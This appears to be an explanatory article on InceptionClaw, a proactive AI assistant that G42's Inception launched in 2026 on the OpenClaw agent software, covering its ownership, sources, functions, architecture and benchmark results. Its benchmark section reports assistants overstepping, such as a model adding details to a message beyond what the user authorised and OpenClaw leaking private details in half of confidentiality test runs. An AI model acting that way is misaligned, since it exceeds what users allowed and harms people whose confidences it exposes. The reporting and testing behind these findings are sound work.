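# InceptionClaw, the AI assistant launched by G42's Inception in May 2026

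## What was launched in May 2026, and by whom?

In May 2026, Inception, an Abu Dhabi software company that belongs to the technology group G42, launched InceptionClaw, an AI assistant for company executives and government officials. The assistant monitors a user's work calendar, mailbox and project-management tools, sends summaries and warnings unprompted, and can draft messages, create files and send them on the user's behalf. It runs on OpenClaw, a free AI agent program. Inception adds its own platform, Catalyst, and language models from Compass, a service of its sister company Core42. Inception markets the product as "sovereign", mainly meaning that the data stay under the jurisdiction of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

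Inception announced InceptionClaw on 5 May 2026 and unveiled it the same day at Make it in the Emirates, an industrial fair at the ADNEC Centre in Abu Dhabi. Before the fair, Inception had promised only "a new solution" at its stand in Hall 8, alongside demonstrations of older products such as (In)Alpha, which helps investment managers make decisions.

According to G42's press release, *Inception launches InceptionClaw, a sovereign AI super assistant*, Inception's executive leadership could use the assistant immediately, and a rollout across the rest of G42 would begin that month. Companies and government bodies outside the group could apply to Inception for early access. Organisations already looking at other assistants could request a "sovereign readiness assessment", in which Inception identifies where their current tools fall short on compliance and data residency (the requirement to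 store and process data inside a given country). Because Inception also sells an alternative to those tools, the assessment is closer to a sales consultation than to an audit.

At the May launch, Inception's own managers were using the assistant, there was a plan to extend it to the parent group, G42, and everyone else had to apply. The release gives no price, test results or date for general sale, and mentions no customer outside G42. The product sheet and product page don't include these details either, and there seems to be no outside test of the assistant.

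The marketing makes stronger claims than the terms. In the product sheet, Inception (2026) uses the heading "Proven at Scale" and the phrase "deployed and trusted at national scale". Both appear in a passage on why a buyer should choose Inception, and a charitable reading is that they refer to the company's other products, though the sheet names no deployment of any of them. It also presents InceptionClaw as a foundation for "1 billion digital agents", echoing a target G42 set earlier in 2026 for the end of that year.

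### Language models, agents and proactive assistants

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, summarise and answer questions. If you give it a forty-page contract and ask for the riskiest clauses, it returns a few paragraphs but doesn't send any emails or change any files.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and uses software tools to carry out a task, instead of only answering in text. The surrounding software gives the model a list of tools, such as a calendar search or a command that sends a message. The model outputs the name of a tool and the input for it. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text given to the model, and the model produces the next step, until the task is finished. For example, an agent asked to set up a meeting with two colleagues can search all three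 calendars, find a free hour and send the invitations.

A proactive assistant watches a user's accounts and reports or acts without waiting for a request. Suppose an office moves a minister's meeting at eleven at night. By seven the next morning, the assistant has sent the minister a message warning that the new time conflicts with a flight. Turning an agent into a proactive assistant can take little technical work, because a timer or an incoming email can start the same loop as a typed request. The release makes proactivity the main selling point: "Most AI assistants wait to be asked. InceptionClaw does not." One of its examples, a summary that arrives every Sunday evening, is less proactive because the executive requests it once and the assistant repeats it.

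An assistant of this kind needs access to the accounts it monitors even when no one is using it. Buyers therefore have to trust the company that runs it, in this case G42, a group with close ties to the state.

### G42, its owners and its break with China

G42 is a holding company for AI businesses, with subsidiaries in data centres, cloud computing, health care and satellites. It started in 2018 under the Royal Group of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. He is G42's chairman and controlling shareholder and the UAE's national security adviser, according to Lim (2024) in Fortune magazine's *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*. The Abu Dhabi Media Office also lists him as Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi.

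The other known owners acquired their stakes later. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, took a stake in 2020 when it merged two of its technology firms, Injazat and Khazna, into the group. The American private equity firm Silver Lake paid $800 million for a minority stake in 2021, and Microsoft followed in 2024. G42 rarely discloses equity figures. Its board includes the head of Mubadala, the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, and Silver Lake's co-chief executive Egon Durban.

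These ties may count in the product's favour for a UAE ministry, since the supplier's controlling shareholder is already in charge of national security. A foreign government, or a company in a dispute with the Emirati state, would have reason to see them differently. In 2019 The New York Times reported claims that ToTok, a messaging app with G42 as its registered shareholder, was used for surveillance, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. Fortune (2024) still mentioned the spying allegations when it covered Microsoft's investment. The allegations concern a different product and prove nothing about InceptionClaw, but a buyer would want to ask about them before connecting a minister's mailbox.

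American officials worried instead about G42's extensive links with Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, the genetics firm BGI and the telecoms manufacturer Huawei, which is under US sanctions. After The New York Times reported on these ties in November 2023, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) asked the Commerce Department to examine G42 for the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, alleged that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with a network of companies that materially support the Chinese military. G42 denied the newspaper's report and said that its strategy since 2022 had been to align with its American partners and not engage with Chinese companies.

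In February 2024, Xiao said in an interview for Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024) that all of G42's earlier investments in China "are already divested". But EnterpriseAM's *G42’s China-focused fund is now run by Lunate* cites a later Bloomberg report that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment manager, had taken charge of 42X, a $10 billion fund that G42 launched in 2022. The fund held stakes in ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. If the report is right, at least part of the divestment was a handover within Abu Dhabi, which is a weaker break with China than a sale to outsiders.

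In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, after what it described as close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. Both companies also made commitments on AI safety and security under an assurance agreement. Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser at the White House, called the partnership a "positive development" because it gave G42 an alternative to Huawei.

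American policy has since moved much further in the same direction. On 10 July 2026, two months after InceptionClaw's launch, the Commerce Department raised the UAE's standing under its export rules and allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without individual licences, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* lists G42 among those companies. Thirty months earlier, Gallagher had asked the same department to consider blacklisting G42. The approval helps secure G42's supply of computing power, but it has little bearing on how the group would treat a customer's correspondence, because the American concern was that US technology would leak to China.

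### From research institute to Inception42

Inception is slightly older than its parent, G42. It opened in late 2017 as the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence, a research centre that brought scientists to Abu Dhabi from universities such as Oxford, Stanford and Tsinghua, according to Middle East AI News' *First commercial product from G42's Inception announced*. Its best-known work is Jais, a language model for Arabic and English that it developed with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and released in August 2023. G42 shortened the institute's name to Inception that year.

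In October 2023 G42 merged Inception with G42 Cloud and Injazat to form Core42, and Inception's chief executive, Andrew Jackson, became Core42's chief AI officer. In August 2024 G42 re-established Inception as a separate company, again led by Jackson, and released 20 Jais models under Inception's name. This history helps to explain why Core42 now supplies the language models and data controls for InceptionClaw.

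In 2025 Inception turned from research to selling software. Ashish Koshy, previously its chief operating officer, became chief executive that June, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *The 100 NRIs* (2026). Its first fully commercial product was a purchasing system called (In)Business Procurement, which G42 itself was the first to install, as it was with InceptionClaw a year later. In the procurement announcement, as Middle East AI News reported it, G42's average procurement time fell from three months to ten days. That is a reduction of almost 90%, but the announcement gives it as a 40% improvement. Such figures need checking because the group is reporting on its own use of its own product, and it has published none for InceptionClaw.

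Inception changed its name to Inception42 within weeks of launching InceptionClaw. The new name began to appear in June 2026, first on the company's website, social media accounts and email systems, according to Campaign Middle East's *G42's Inception rebrands to Inception42*. Alan Griffin, the company's head of marketing, explained that the business had "evolved faster than its brand", having begun as a research institute and now deploying AI agents inside governments and large companies. The rebrand also ties the company to a national goal, announced by Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, of running half of government operations on such agents. The new name's resemblance to Core42 and Space42 is almost certainly deliberate, though Griffin does not mention it.

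Nothing suggests that ownership or management changed along with the name. Griffin said the message to existing clients was continuity. Koshy was still chief executive in November, when he discussed Inception42's five-year partnership with OpenAI in a CNN Business Arabic interview (نوفل, 2026, *الرئيس التنفيذي لـ«إنسبشن 42»: تجربة الإمارات في الذكاء الاصطناعي تعطي دروساً*). "Inception" and "Inception42" are therefore two names for one company, and the older name is the right one for the events of May.

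### Where the information comes from

Nearly all public information about InceptionClaw comes from its maker, though the volume of coverage can hide this. The state news agency WAM distributed the announcement on the day of the launch. *Inception Launches InceptionClaw Sovereign AI Super Assistant* (Ali, 2026), on the news site UrduPoint, has a reporter's byline but repeats the press release almost word for word. Finding the same claim about tamper-proof records on several sites therefore does not mean that it has been independently confirmed.

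Some rewrites of the release add unsupported claims and errors. Middle East AI News' *Inception launches sovereign AI super assistant for enterprise*, which carries a note that AI assisted in its writing and editing, restates the release and adds its own praise. For example, it concludes that the group's data controls make sovereign AI "a technical fact rather than a policy aspiration", but cites no test or document to support this. It also attributes the Compass models to Inception, although Compass is a Core42 service.

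Two company documents go beyond the release. The product sheet briefly lists the intended buyers and eight layers of security, and on a short product page Inception calls the assistant "the first UAE-native, sovereign super assistant". Both are advertising, but they state that the product is built on OpenClaw, a fact of some importance that the text of the release omits. At least one trade publication, CXO Insight Middle East, included this fact in a subheading above its copy of the release, *Inception launches InceptionClaw, a sovereign AI super assistant* (2026).

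The closest thing to independent reporting from the launch is a single newspaper interview. For *InceptionClaw launched at MIITE*, published in the Abu Dhabi paper Aletihad, Ibrahim (2026) spoke to Chandan Rajah, Inception's senior vice president for technology. Rajah gave details that the release lacks, including that the language models run on G42's own infrastructure at Core42. He called the product "trusted and proven", though the only users named in the release were Inception's own executives. He also called it "fully homegrown", but Ibrahim reports that it includes some open-source components. The article does not identify them, so it does not explain where the "Claw" in the name comes from.

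## What does the assistant do for an executive or an official?

Inception offers InceptionClaw as something close to a private secretary. The functions below are the ones that Inception and G42 describe.

### Functions and connectors

Most of the other functions depend on monitoring the user's accounts. According to G42, the resulting briefs, alerts and audio summaries arrive in Teams, email or a messaging app before the user has opened anything. A morning brief covers the user's week and ranks items from several sources by priority. A good one would place Tuesday's board meeting next to the chairman's unanswered email and the overdue project the board will ask about. The user would otherwise have to collect these from three programs. The user can also ask for a recurring brief, such as the Sunday evening summary.

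In another of G42's examples, an executive walks into a difficult meeting with a competitor analysis that the assistant prepared overnight. Much of the material for that analysis would have to come from outside the company's own accounts, and G42 doesn't say where the assistant would find it. In the Aletihad article on the launch, Ibrahim lists financial research, document analysis, project tracking and procurement as "potential use cases", which is a weaker claim than saying the product handles them today.

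The assistant can also act on what it finds. Besides drafting and sending messages, it can produce documents, presentations and interactive dashboards, according to Inception's product page. Inception's Chandan Rajah told Ibrahim that InceptionClaw turns information into action, while typical assistants present information and leave the user to act on it. A person must approve "high-stakes" actions, but G42 doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether the assistant could send an ordinary reply to a colleague without approval.

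The assistant can turn a written report into a podcast with several synthetic voices, which suits a commute or other time away from a desk. Users can also speak to the assistant on a phone or computer. Podcast listeners can't easily skim back or check a figure against its source, so they are more likely to miss errors than if they read a written brief.

According to the product sheet, the assistant also has a memory that keeps context "across sessions, users, and workflows". Memory across sessions is useful because an official has to explain only once that a certain ambassador always gets a same-day answer. Sharing memory across users is more sensitive in a ministry, and the sheet gives no rule for what one official's assistant may pass on to another's.

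A connector lets the assistant read from or write to an outside service. G42 names connectors for Microsoft 365 (email, calendar and Teams), for SharePoint, where many organisations keep their documents, and for the project-management service Monday.com. Inception's product page also lists the social network X, the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs "and more". ElevenLabs presumably supplies the voices for the audio briefings. If so, the text of a briefing might have to leave Inception's own systems. An organisation that uses Google for email, or its own system for correspondence, would need connectors that Inception doesn't name.

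### The Sunday evening brief, step by step

G42 describes how the Sunday brief starts and what the executive receives. The steps in between are inferred from *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, the manual for the timer in OpenClaw, the open-source program underneath InceptionClaw. The version of the manual used here dates from shortly before the launch, and one of its examples is a "Morning brief" at seven o'clock. Inception may have replaced parts of this scheduling system with its own.

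1. The executive asks once for a summary of the coming week, every Sunday at six. G42 describes this step.
2. The agent saves the request as a job, which consists of a schedule, an instruction to the model in ordinary words, and an address for the result. This is inferred.
3. At six on Sunday the timer starts the agent and gives it the saved instruction in place of a typed request. This is inferred too.
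4. The model calls the connectors one after another and receives the week's appointments, the unanswered mail and the project items that are due. G42 names the connectors and says that briefs draw on several sources, but the particular calls are inferred.
5. The model ranks the items and writes the summary. G42 promises a "prioritized" result without giving the criteria.
6. The software sends the summary to Teams, email or a messaging app, as G42 describes.
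7. The system logs what it did. G42 promises a record of every action. OpenClaw also keeps a history of each job, but by default it trims a large history file to the latest 2,000 lines, so a complete record would need different settings or a separate log.

Nearly all of this is ordinary software. Timers, mailbox searches and automatic messages are decades old. If a run fails because of a network fault, OpenClaw retries after 30 seconds, then waits longer before each further attempt. The new part is steps 4 and 5, where the language model chooses what to look up and what to leave out. Omissions are the hardest errors to notice, because someone reading a brief with nine well-written items can't tell from it that a tenth is missing.

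By default, OpenClaw starts this kind of scheduled job in a new session, without the earlier conversation. An executive who told the assistant on Friday to drop a subject might therefore find it back at the top of the list on Sunday. OpenClaw also offers sessions that persist between runs, and the memory that Inception advertises may solve the same problem.

### Deciding what deserves an interruption

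The executive chooses when the Sunday brief arrives, so an unnecessary item only takes a few seconds to read. For an alert, the software has to choose the timing as well as the content, and a mistake can interrupt a meeting or a night's sleep.

OpenClaw leaves the language model to decide when to alert the user. By default, OpenClaw starts a check every 30 minutes, and its manual suggests telling the model to report only changes that need attention. The model either writes an alert or returns a fixed reply meaning that there is nothing to report, which OpenClaw hides from the user. If Inception kept this default, "continuously monitors" would mean 48 checks a day, any of which could interrupt the user unnecessarily. According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, more recent versions let the user set quiet hours. Inception hasn't published how often its assistant checks or what rule it uses to decide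 when to alert the user.

Choosing which emails should interrupt an official is hard because even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official receives 200 emails in a day and 4 of them deserve an interruption. A filter that catches 95% of the important emails and wrongly flags 5% of the others will, on average, flag 3.8 of the 4 important emails and 9.8 of the other 196. The official gets about 14 alerts a day, of which fewer than 4 matter.

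False alarms outnumber useful alerts because there are 49 ordinary emails for every important one. For even half of the alerts to matter, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about 2% of the ordinary mail. A stricter filter usually misses more important emails, and this one, which catches 95% of them, already misses about one per five-day week. An official who gets used to dismissing alerts will miss more.

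The importance of a message often depends on facts outside its text. "Can you call me?" may be trivial or the most urgent message of the day, depending on who sent it and on what the official already knows from a phone call that the assistant didn't hear. *ProAgentBench* (2026), a test built on recordings of real computer use, separates deciding whether the user needs help from deciding what to offer. One of its measures is recall, the share of real needs that the assistant detects. The 95% in the example is recall, and the example shows that high recall guarantees little by itself.

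*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how people judge the timing and extent of such help. Ten language models were given access to simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and payment apps belonging to 50 invented people. Events arrived one at a time, and at each checkpoint the model could look things up and then alert the user, prepare something, carry out an action or do nothing. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, responded acceptably in 72.88% of cases. Across all ten models, 56% of responses in work-related scenarios were acceptable.

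Of the responses that the annotators rejected, 61% came too early or went too far. Doing nothing was often the right response, but the older Gemini 3.1 Pro did nothing in only 4% of cases, compared with 30% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the checkpoints that both models faced, the older model intervened 29 percentage points more often, and its rate of acceptable responses was 15 points lower.

An assistant can go too far by adding a few words. In one scenario, the user had authorised a message containing only "kitchen sneakers". Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had looked up this restriction but still added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected the message as excessive. For a diplomat or a minister, a helpful addition like this could be worse than sending no message.

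The percentages don't predict how often a real user would be annoyed. Pei and colleagues built every scenario around some need, but real inboxes have long stretches in which nothing happens. They used annotators with broadly similar backgrounds, and they reset the simulation at each checkpoint, so needless alerts didn't build up over a day.

OpenAI's models are the most relevant because G42's launch text specifies "GPT-5.x" models. In HALO, GPT-5.6 Luna did nothing in only 2.5% of cases and responded acceptably in 52%. In an earlier test, *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model played a phone user while another watched and offered help. GPT-5 made an offer in 28% of its turns, the highest rate of the seven models, against 13% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. "GPT-5.x" covers many models, and Inception's instructions may make whichever one it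 uses less active, but an early customer should probably expect too many alerts rather than too few.

The assistant also performed inconsistently in the same experiment. It could act only after the simulated user had accepted its proposal, similar to the approvals in InceptionClaw. The best models completed about 42% of the 143 tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded at least once in four attempts on 60.8% of the tasks, but succeeded all four times on only 18.2%, so a single successful demonstration is weak evidence that a service will work every Sunday. These models are now old, and newer ones should do better.

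### How reliably do agents do office work?

Agents are fairly good at simple document work and much worse at long, connected jobs. *DocOps* (2026) tested agents on document editing, and the best combination, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, passed 67.1% of the tasks. Averaged over the different agent programs tested with it, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the simplest edits and 23.7% of the hardest workflows, in which each step depends on earlier ones. Correcting a heading is a simple edit, while preparing a minister's slides so that every figure matches a spreadsheet and last month's report is closer to a workflow.

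*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested AI agents on 200 Word, Excel and PowerPoint tasks from an exam that certifies people in office software, and checked the results against 7,118 criteria. Codex scored 68.8% and Anthropic's Claude Code 53.0%, both below the paper's reference score. The agents could usually write code that ran, but they often failed to carry out the right operation in the Office program. The test is relevant to InceptionClaw's promised documents and presentations, but much less to its briefings, which are mostly plain text.

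*Claw-Anything* (2026), published the month InceptionClaw launched, comes closer to the conditions in which an always-on assistant works. It simulated more than three months of a person's digital activity across dozens of services, including irrelevant events and contradictory records, and set 200 tasks, some of which copied OpenClaw's periodic check. GPT-5.5 passed 34.5% of the tasks on a single try and 20.0% on all three of three tries. In a separate comparison, agents passed 25.9% of the tasks users requested and 6.7% of those the agents had to notice for themselves. More noise and longer histories lowered the scores. The most common failure was finding the right information but not acting on it correctly.

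The designers made the tasks difficult on purpose, a language model helped grade them, and the agents ran in a program called OpenHarness instead of OpenClaw, so the results don't mean that two out of three InceptionClaw briefs would be faulty. The gap between requested and unrequested work is more informative than either figure, because InceptionClaw's main selling point is that it does work without being asked.

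In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) compared OpenClaw itself, as installed, with Fo, a competing assistant sold by their employer, Wajo AI. They ran both in a simulated world of businesses, inboxes and people who reply to messages. OpenClaw completed 42% of the errands and Fo completed 71%. Each errand ran three times, and OpenClaw succeeded all three times on 22% of them.

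Other tests were traps in which the right move was to hold back or ask. OpenClaw avoided a violation in 74% of these runs, against 94% for Fo. In one trap, a building manager emailed the assistant asking it to contact a removal company that the user had never mentioned. OpenClaw checked with the user first all three times. But in 14 of the 28 email runs that tested whether it kept confidences, private details reached someone who shouldn't have had them.

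Wajo designed the test, chose the tasks and sells the assistant that won, so the size of the gap deserves some suspicion. OpenClaw also had fewer tools and no list for tracking open tasks. The Wajo team reread OpenClaw's 46 apparent violations and classed 15 as clear harm and 30 as open to dispute.

Olieslagers and colleagues also gave three language models the same tools as Fo and only a one-sentence instruction, and they completed 50% to 64% of the errands. The software around a model can therefore change its results considerably. Inception has added its own platform and controls to OpenClaw, which could put InceptionClaw well above 42% or, if they block too much, below it.

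An organisation with early access could test how well the assistant chooses which emails should interrupt an executive. For two weeks, an aide would mark the emails that had deserved an interruption, without seeing the assistant's alerts. Comparing the aide's list with the alerts would show how many false alarms the assistant raised and how many emails it missed, two figures that Inception's marketing leaves out.

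## What is it built from?

InceptionClaw has three main layers. OpenClaw runs the agent, Inception's Catalyst platform manages it, and Core42's Compass service connects it to an OpenAI language model. Inception has not published a technical description of how the layers fit together, and it may have changed parts of OpenClaw.

### OpenClaw's origin and licence

OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a weekend project by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, who first called it WhatsApp Relay, or Warelay. By January 2026 he had renamed it Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's language model Claude, and Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. He changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw three days later. The "Claw" in InceptionClaw comes from the original pun. InceptionClaw runs on models from OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic.

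By then OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where a star is a public bookmark. By 2 March it had 247,000. Early users had it send emails, summarise inboxes, manage calendars and check in to flights from an ordinary chat app, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Three months later, Inception was advertising much the same functions for InceptionClaw, except flight check-in.

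In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would take over the project. OpenClaw uses the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as copies keep the copyright notice, so Inception could build a commercial product on it without paying or asking permission. The licence also doesn't require Inception to publish its changes, so a customer's security team can read OpenClaw's code but not necessarily the code it would be buying. InceptionClaw launched before the foundation released OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August 2026, so it must have started on an earlier version. Inception's product pages don't give a version number.

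Steinberger designed OpenClaw for one person on one computer. His slogan was "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." and he contrasted OpenClaw with subscription services that keep a user's data on someone else's servers. Inception has turned it into a service for organisations. A customer's data will be on someone else's servers unless the customer installs the service on its own premises, an option the product sheet seems to offer to governments.

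### How OpenClaw handles a request

OpenClaw is built around the Gateway, a program that runs continuously. The blogger ppaolo describes it in *OpenClaw Architecture, Explained* as a hub between the chat apps and the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, each run has six stages: intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, reply and persistence.

Suppose an official asks in Teams, "When do I meet the finance minister, and have the papers arrived?" The Gateway receives the question and assigns it to a session, a continuing conversation with its own stored history. Each session handles one run at a time because two runs at once could interfere with each other's tools or history. If the agent is still working on an earlier question in that session, the new one waits.

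OpenClaw then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives. It consists of OpenClaw's standing instructions, information about the available skills, stored notes, the conversation so far and the new question. The model has no other information about the official, apart from what it learned in training.

The model requests a calendar search. OpenClaw runs the search, adds the result (Tuesday at ten) to the text and sends everything back to the model, which then requests a mailbox search for the papers. Using both results, the model writes an answer. OpenClaw posts the answer in Teams and saves the exchange. This short question took three calls to the model, each with more text than the last. A harder task can take many more, and by default OpenClaw lets a run continue for up to 48 hours.

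The assistant's memory is also text. According to *OpenClaw*, an anonymous overview of the software's design, the agent keeps lasting notes in files such as MEMORY.md and a transcript of each conversation. The model doesn't change when an official explains that a certain ambassador always gets a same-day answer, so OpenClaw has to save that fact in a file and give it to the model again later. When a conversation grows too long for the model, OpenClaw replaces older parts with a summary, and details not saved elsewhere can disappear. Inception also advertises a memory that works across users, which is probably its own addition because OpenClaw began as a personal program.

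A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which holds a short description and instructions to the model in ordinary language. A skill for board briefings might list the folders to search, the order of the sections and the maximum length. Writing a skill can require no programming, though a skill may include code. If skills share a name, OpenClaw uses the copy in the agent's own workspace first, then a shared copy, then the one that came with the software, so a ministry could replace a standard briefing skill with its own. OpenClaw's newer documentation also describes lists that limit which skills each agent may use. ClawHub is a public registry of skills, but Inception promises a "curated" marketplace in which it has reviewed every skill.

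The Gateway, not the model, runs the timer for scheduled work such as the Sunday brief, according to OpenClaw's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*. It saves each job to disk, so a restart doesn't erase it. OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* also describes an optional feature called "inferred commitments", which detects when something mentioned in ordinary conversation will need a follow-up, stores a short-lived note and raises the matter at a later check. If an official mentions on Monday that a contract should arrive by Thursday, the assistant might ask about it on Friday, even if the official never requested a reminder. It is not known whether InceptionClaw includes this feature.

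OpenClaw also has hooks, which are points in the loop where added code can run. A hook that runs before each tool call can change the input or block the call, and lower-priority code can't undo a block. Other hooks can cancel an outgoing message or refuse to install a skill. These hooks would be natural places for Inception to attach its approval queue and its checks on skills without rewriting the loop. OpenClaw already has approval gates that ask a person before running shell commands, which are text commands that control the computer directly.

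### Catalyst, or Cortex

Catalyst is Inception's platform for organisations that run many agents. Inception's *Catalyst* lists three components:

- **Agent Builder** is for making agents. Inception aims it at "citizen AI developers", meaning staff who aren't professional programmers.
- **Agent Universe** is a marketplace where staff can find agents and automated workflows, along with other applications from Inception and outside suppliers.
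- **Command Center** is for supervising agents. Administrators can monitor and govern all of an organisation's agents in one place, including some on other platforms.

Command Center matters most for InceptionClaw. Ibrahim reports that organisations can use it to track the assistant's actions. If a ministry gives the assistant to 300 officials, someone has to know which copies are running and what they have done. OpenClaw's original user had one assistant on one computer and could look at the screen. Inception describes Catalyst in only a few promotional sentences and doesn't explain how it connects to OpenClaw.

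In its product sheet, Inception calls the platform beneath the assistant Cortex and doesn't mention Catalyst. G42 names Catalyst in its press release and doesn't mention Cortex. Cortex could be an older name for Catalyst, a part of it, or a separate system. Inception also promises a "unified fleet command center" and a marketplace for skills in the sheet, which sound like Command Center and Agent Universe, so the two names probably refer to the same platform or to overlapping ones. A customer would still need to know which system the assistant runs on, since a security review or a contract has to name the system it covers.

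### Compass and the "GPT-5.x" models

Compass gives software developers access to language models from many companies. They write their program for one interface and can then switch models without rewriting it. Core42 opened the service quietly in January 2024 and had processed about 150 billion tokens by the time the second version launched that July, according to Qualcomm's *G42’s Core42 Launches Compass 2.0* (2024). A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. By April 2026 the catalogue had more than 50 models from suppliers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, according to Core42's *Compass Brochure Download* (2026).

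The "Compass GPT-5.x models" that G42 refers to are OpenAI's, though the phrase could suggest that Core42 developed them. Core42's *Overview* of Compass describes GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as OpenAI models. Core42's *Models* lists the version of GPT-5 as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", the same name that OpenAI's *GPT-5* uses for a fixed version of its model. Compass also offers GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, all of which appear in OpenAI's *Compare models*.

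"GPT-5.x" refers to a family of models, and Core42 doesn't offer all of them from the same country. The dates and locations below come from Core42's *2025 Changelog* (2025), *2026 Changelog* (2026) and list of models.

| Model | Added to Compass | Location |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 August 2025 | UAE from 31 October 2025 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29 August 2025 | "Global", then Sweden from 26 June 2026 |
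| GPT-5.1 | 20 January 2026 | UAE from 22 January 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 February 2026 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 April 2026 | "Global", then Sweden from 10 June 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 June 2026 | Sweden |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 29 July 2026 | Sweden |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23 September 2026 | UAE |

At the launch on 5 May, G42 promised that all data would stay under UAE jurisdiction. The newest GPT-5.x model that Core42 had explicitly placed in the UAE by then was GPT-5.1, so InceptionClaw probably started with GPT-5.1 or GPT-5. GPT-5.2 is also possible, and Inception may have had a private arrangement that isn't in the public changelog. If the assistant started with GPT-5.1, the GPT-5.5 results in tests such as *Claw-Anything* come from a newer model than executives were using in May.

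Compass now offers newer models alongside the GPT-5.x family. Core42's *Model Deprecations and Retirements* lists no GPT-5.x model as withdrawn or about to be withdrawn. Inception has been able to move the assistant to GPT-6 Sol in the UAE since September, but it hasn't announced doing so.

Such a change will come eventually, and Inception doesn't fully control when. Core42 withdraws models according to their suppliers' schedules, and Microsoft publishes retirement dates for the OpenAI models it sells. Once Core42 has retired a model, requests to it return errors. Inception would have to switch the assistant to another model before then and test it again, because a new model can behave quite differently with the same tools, as the two versions of Gemini did in HALO.

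The models are cheap to run compared with an executive's time. Core42's *Model Pricing* from April 2026 lists GPT-5.1 at $1.25 per million tokens sent to the model and $10 per million tokens it produces. If the assistant checked a user's accounts 48 times a day, OpenClaw's default, and each check sent 20,000 tokens and produced 500 (both invented figures), the daily cost would be $1.20 for input and $0.24 for output, or about $43 per user in a 30-day month. Tasks with many steps would add to this, since OpenClaw resends the growing text at every step.

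### Who runs the models?

Microsoft almost certainly runs the GPT-5.x models that Compass offers. In its April brochure, Core42 writes that Compass "runs in Azure UAE". Azure is Microsoft's cloud, and the locations in the changelog, UAE North and Sweden Central, are Microsoft's names for groups of its data centres. Customers who want a private connection to Compass need an Azure account, according to Core42's *Compass API FAQs*. For more on usage limits, Core42 refers readers to those of Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. The second version of Compass already included "Azure OpenAI GPT-4 family models", according to CXO Insight Middle East.

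Inception's Chandan Rajah gave Ibrahim a different impression when he said that the models run "within G42 infrastructure in Core42". That is true of some models Compass offers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and which Core42 runs on its own cloud in the UAE. Core42 can't do this with GPT-5.x because OpenAI doesn't offer it for download. Rajah may have meant that requests pass through Core42's service, or he may have counted Core42's part of Azure as G42 infrastructure. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has called Core42's Sovereign Public Cloud "powered by Azure" in a statement on the website of the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement.

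### Compass One, the planned successor

Core42 previewed Compass One, a new generation of the service, at the GITEX Global technology fair in December 2026. It developed Compass One with a Microsoft engineering team. *Core42 previews Compass One, a sovereign AI runtime* (Williams, 2026) lists five functions: Connect, Control, Route, Execute and Assure. A customer connects its models and agent software through one interface and sets rules for which models may handle its data, and where. For each request, Compass One selects a permitted model, cloud and type of chip. Agents then carry out the task, and the system records the reason for each choice.

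The main change is that Compass One will follow the customer's rules to choose where a model runs, a decision customers make themselves in the present Compass, as Al Bayan's *«كور 42» تكشف عن منصة «Compass One» خلال «جيتكس جلوبال»* (2026) explains. If a ministry allowed only models in the UAE to read its correspondence, Compass One could send an email summary to GPT-6 Sol in the UAE and a question about public news to GPT-5.6 in Sweden. Core42 also promises that the system can refuse requests that would break the rules. This would be useful for an assistant whose supplier offers two-thirds of its GPT-5.x models from Sweden, because a developer could no longer move confidential text abroad just by selecting a newer model.

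Compass One can run on Azure or on a private cloud, including one with no connection to outside networks, and its catalogue will include the UAE models Jais, K2 and Falcon. Core42 hasn't published prices, trial terms or the Azure regions that will support it. Williams notes that the technical claims about it still need independent checks in real use. Al Bayan describes most of the functions in the future tense, and neither report gives a release date or mentions InceptionClaw. The new rules may therefore never apply to the assistant, though G42 seems unlikely to leave its own product on the older service for long.

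### How much of it is homegrown?

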